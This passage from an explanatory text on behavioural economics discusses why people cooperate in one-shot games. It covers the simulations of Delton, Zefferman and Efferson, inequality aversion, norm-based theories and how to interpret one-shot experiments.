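Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran Delton and colleagues' simulation under all 750 combinations of conditions they had used. In the original, an agent that defected first could never switch to cooperating. Zefferman replaced this strategy with one that defects once and then cooperates, and generosity in single encounters became less common.

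He then introduced a warier strategy, which defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps cooperating until its partner defects. He also let some agents play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Against such a tolerant partner, a wary agent gains from its first defection and still gets cooperation afterwards. With these changes, generosity in single encounters almost disappeared. Agents even learned to defect in the first round when they had strong evidence that the game would continue.

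In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism from Luke McNally and Colin Tanner. They accept that such hesitant strategies weaken the effect but say that selection still pushes in the same direction. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, add that Zefferman's last result fits their argument, because if defecting first is best even in a long relationship, an agent loses nothing by mistaking that relationship for a single encounter. They had assumed that people already cooperate in long relationships and had not tried to explain why.

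The disagreement is therefore mostly about the assumption that relationships are cooperative. If they are, the simulation explains why some generosity extends to strangers, but it can't explain why they are cooperative in the first place. The objection is weaker against Binmore's account, because he expects different societies to settle on different norms. Zefferman thinks natural selection would have favoured a readiness to learn whatever norms one's group follows. He cites experiments in many societies, in which the importance of markets and the rewards for cooperation in daily life predicted people's play much better than their individual characteristics did.

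### Fairness and norms

People may understand that an encounter is a single event and cooperate because they want something besides money. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. Suppose each of the two traders subtracts 0.6 (an invented figure) from the value of a deal for every unit of difference between their payoffs. The next table gives the resulting values.

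| Trader's own choice | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 75 | −48 |
| Cheat | 57 | 30 |

The monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the traders' dislike of inequality turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each does best to be honest if the other is honest and to cheat if the other cheats. A trader will be honest only if he is at least 81 per cent sure that his partner will be. The same dislike of inequality would make him reject any offer below about 27 per cent of the total in an ultimatum game.

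A preference for fair outcomes explains why risk could affect a one-shot game, since a fair-minded trader has to consider what he loses if his partner cheats. It doesn't explain as easily why players in the dictator game give less when they could also take from the other player. If a dictator cared only about the final division, an option he doesn't want to use shouldn't change his gift.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory fits that finding better because it includes context. She argues that people follow a norm when they believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same. When a situation brings the norm to mind, people find breaking it less attractive, in proportion to the largest loss the breach causes. An honest partner who is cheated loses 60, so a trader who gives that loss a weight of at least 0.75 prefers to be honest with him. In another setting the norm may not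 come to mind, and the same trader would then cheat for the same payoffs. Being able to take money could change what people think a dictator is supposed to do.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured how readily each participant followed norms and used this to explain how people played dictator, ultimatum and other games. Binmore would also expect norms to matter, but he explains their effect differently from Bicchieri. She thinks a norm changes what people want in the present encounter, while he thinks people are following a habit that serves their interests in repeated life. He expects the habit to weaken if they keep playing a game in which it doesn't serve those interests.

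Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, suggest another reason why people might have evolved to reject unfair offers. If others expect a person to reject low offers, they will make him better ones, even if they meet him only once. This works only if proposers can predict how he will react, as they might if most people react the same way.

### Repetition and competition between groups

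Some researchers think generosity evolved because cooperative groups defeated selfish ones. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated dealings and group competition separately and then together. In their game, the first player can transfer any part of his money to the second, who receives double the amount and can then send money back on the same terms. Players can therefore cooperate a little or a lot. Each strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer.

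When pairs dealt with each other 100 times and groups did not compete, generous strategies often spread but never lasted. Increasing the number of exchanges to 1,000 had little or no effect. Generosity did not last because of a strategy called ambiguous reciprocity, which answers small transfers with larger ones but large transfers with smaller ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two players each start an exchange with 10 and that transfers double in value. If both transfer everything, each ends with 20. If an ambiguous player sends only 6 and a very generous partner replies with 9, the ambiguous player ends with 22 and the partner with 13. When everyone sends the maximum, responses to smaller transfers don't affect payoffs, so selection does little to keep those responses strict. They drift until some players are too easily exploited. Ambiguous players then multiply, and more selfish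 players later replace them.

Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation on its own either. It worked only if few people moved between groups, the richer group almost always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the groups competed. Otherwise, migration made the groups too similar for competition to favour the cooperative ones.

Combining repeated dealings with competition between groups often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repeated dealings made generosity profitable within a group, and competition removed groups in which generosity had begun to collapse. This worked even though differences between groups accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. The surviving players were generous with members of their own group but responded to outsiders' generosity with less generosity of their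 own.

The researchers looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. They had 143 people play the game once, with a partner from either their own group or the other one. First movers sent much more to members of their own group. Second movers tended to return more than they had received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was an outsider.

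Of the three simulated histories, only the combined one reliably predicted this pattern. But the experiment covers two groups in one region, and it can't show how their behaviour arose. A learned norm of generosity towards one's own people would lead to the same choices in a single game, whether or not it was related to ancient competition.

### Reading a one-shot experiment

People often use one-shot experiments to predict how others will respond to incentives. If Binmore is right, choices in the first few rounds mostly reflect which everyday situation the game brought to mind. An employer who finds that people share a bonus fairly in a brief trial shouldn't assume that they will still do so after a year. Later rounds, and the same game described differently, would be more informative.

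If Delton and colleagues are right, how much people cooperate in an experiment depends partly on how thoroughly the experimenter has removed any hint of a future meeting. Students who play other students at their own university may cooperate more than strangers in a foreign city would, even with identical payoffs. Efferson and colleagues' results suggest the same difference for another reason, since the students may see each other as members of one group.

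If people care about fairness, a payoff table that lists only money is wrong. The money may form a prisoner's dilemma while the players' actual preferences form a stag hunt, and an assurance that others will cooperate may then work as well as a fine for defecting. These preferences would also carry over into long relationships. *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics* (2022) examines whether results from one-shot games can be used to explain cooperation in those relationships. They can't if the participants were only following habits learned in long relationships, because the explanation would then be circular.

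A low rate of cooperation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that a trader expects 47 per cent of strangers to be honest, as in Sally's average. If he cares only about money, he will cheat, because he can expect about 72 from cheating and 43 from honesty. But the fair-minded trader in the table would also cheat, because he needs to be 81 per cent sure that his partner will be honest. An experiment in which hardly anyone cooperates could therefore include many people who would have been honest with someone they trusted.
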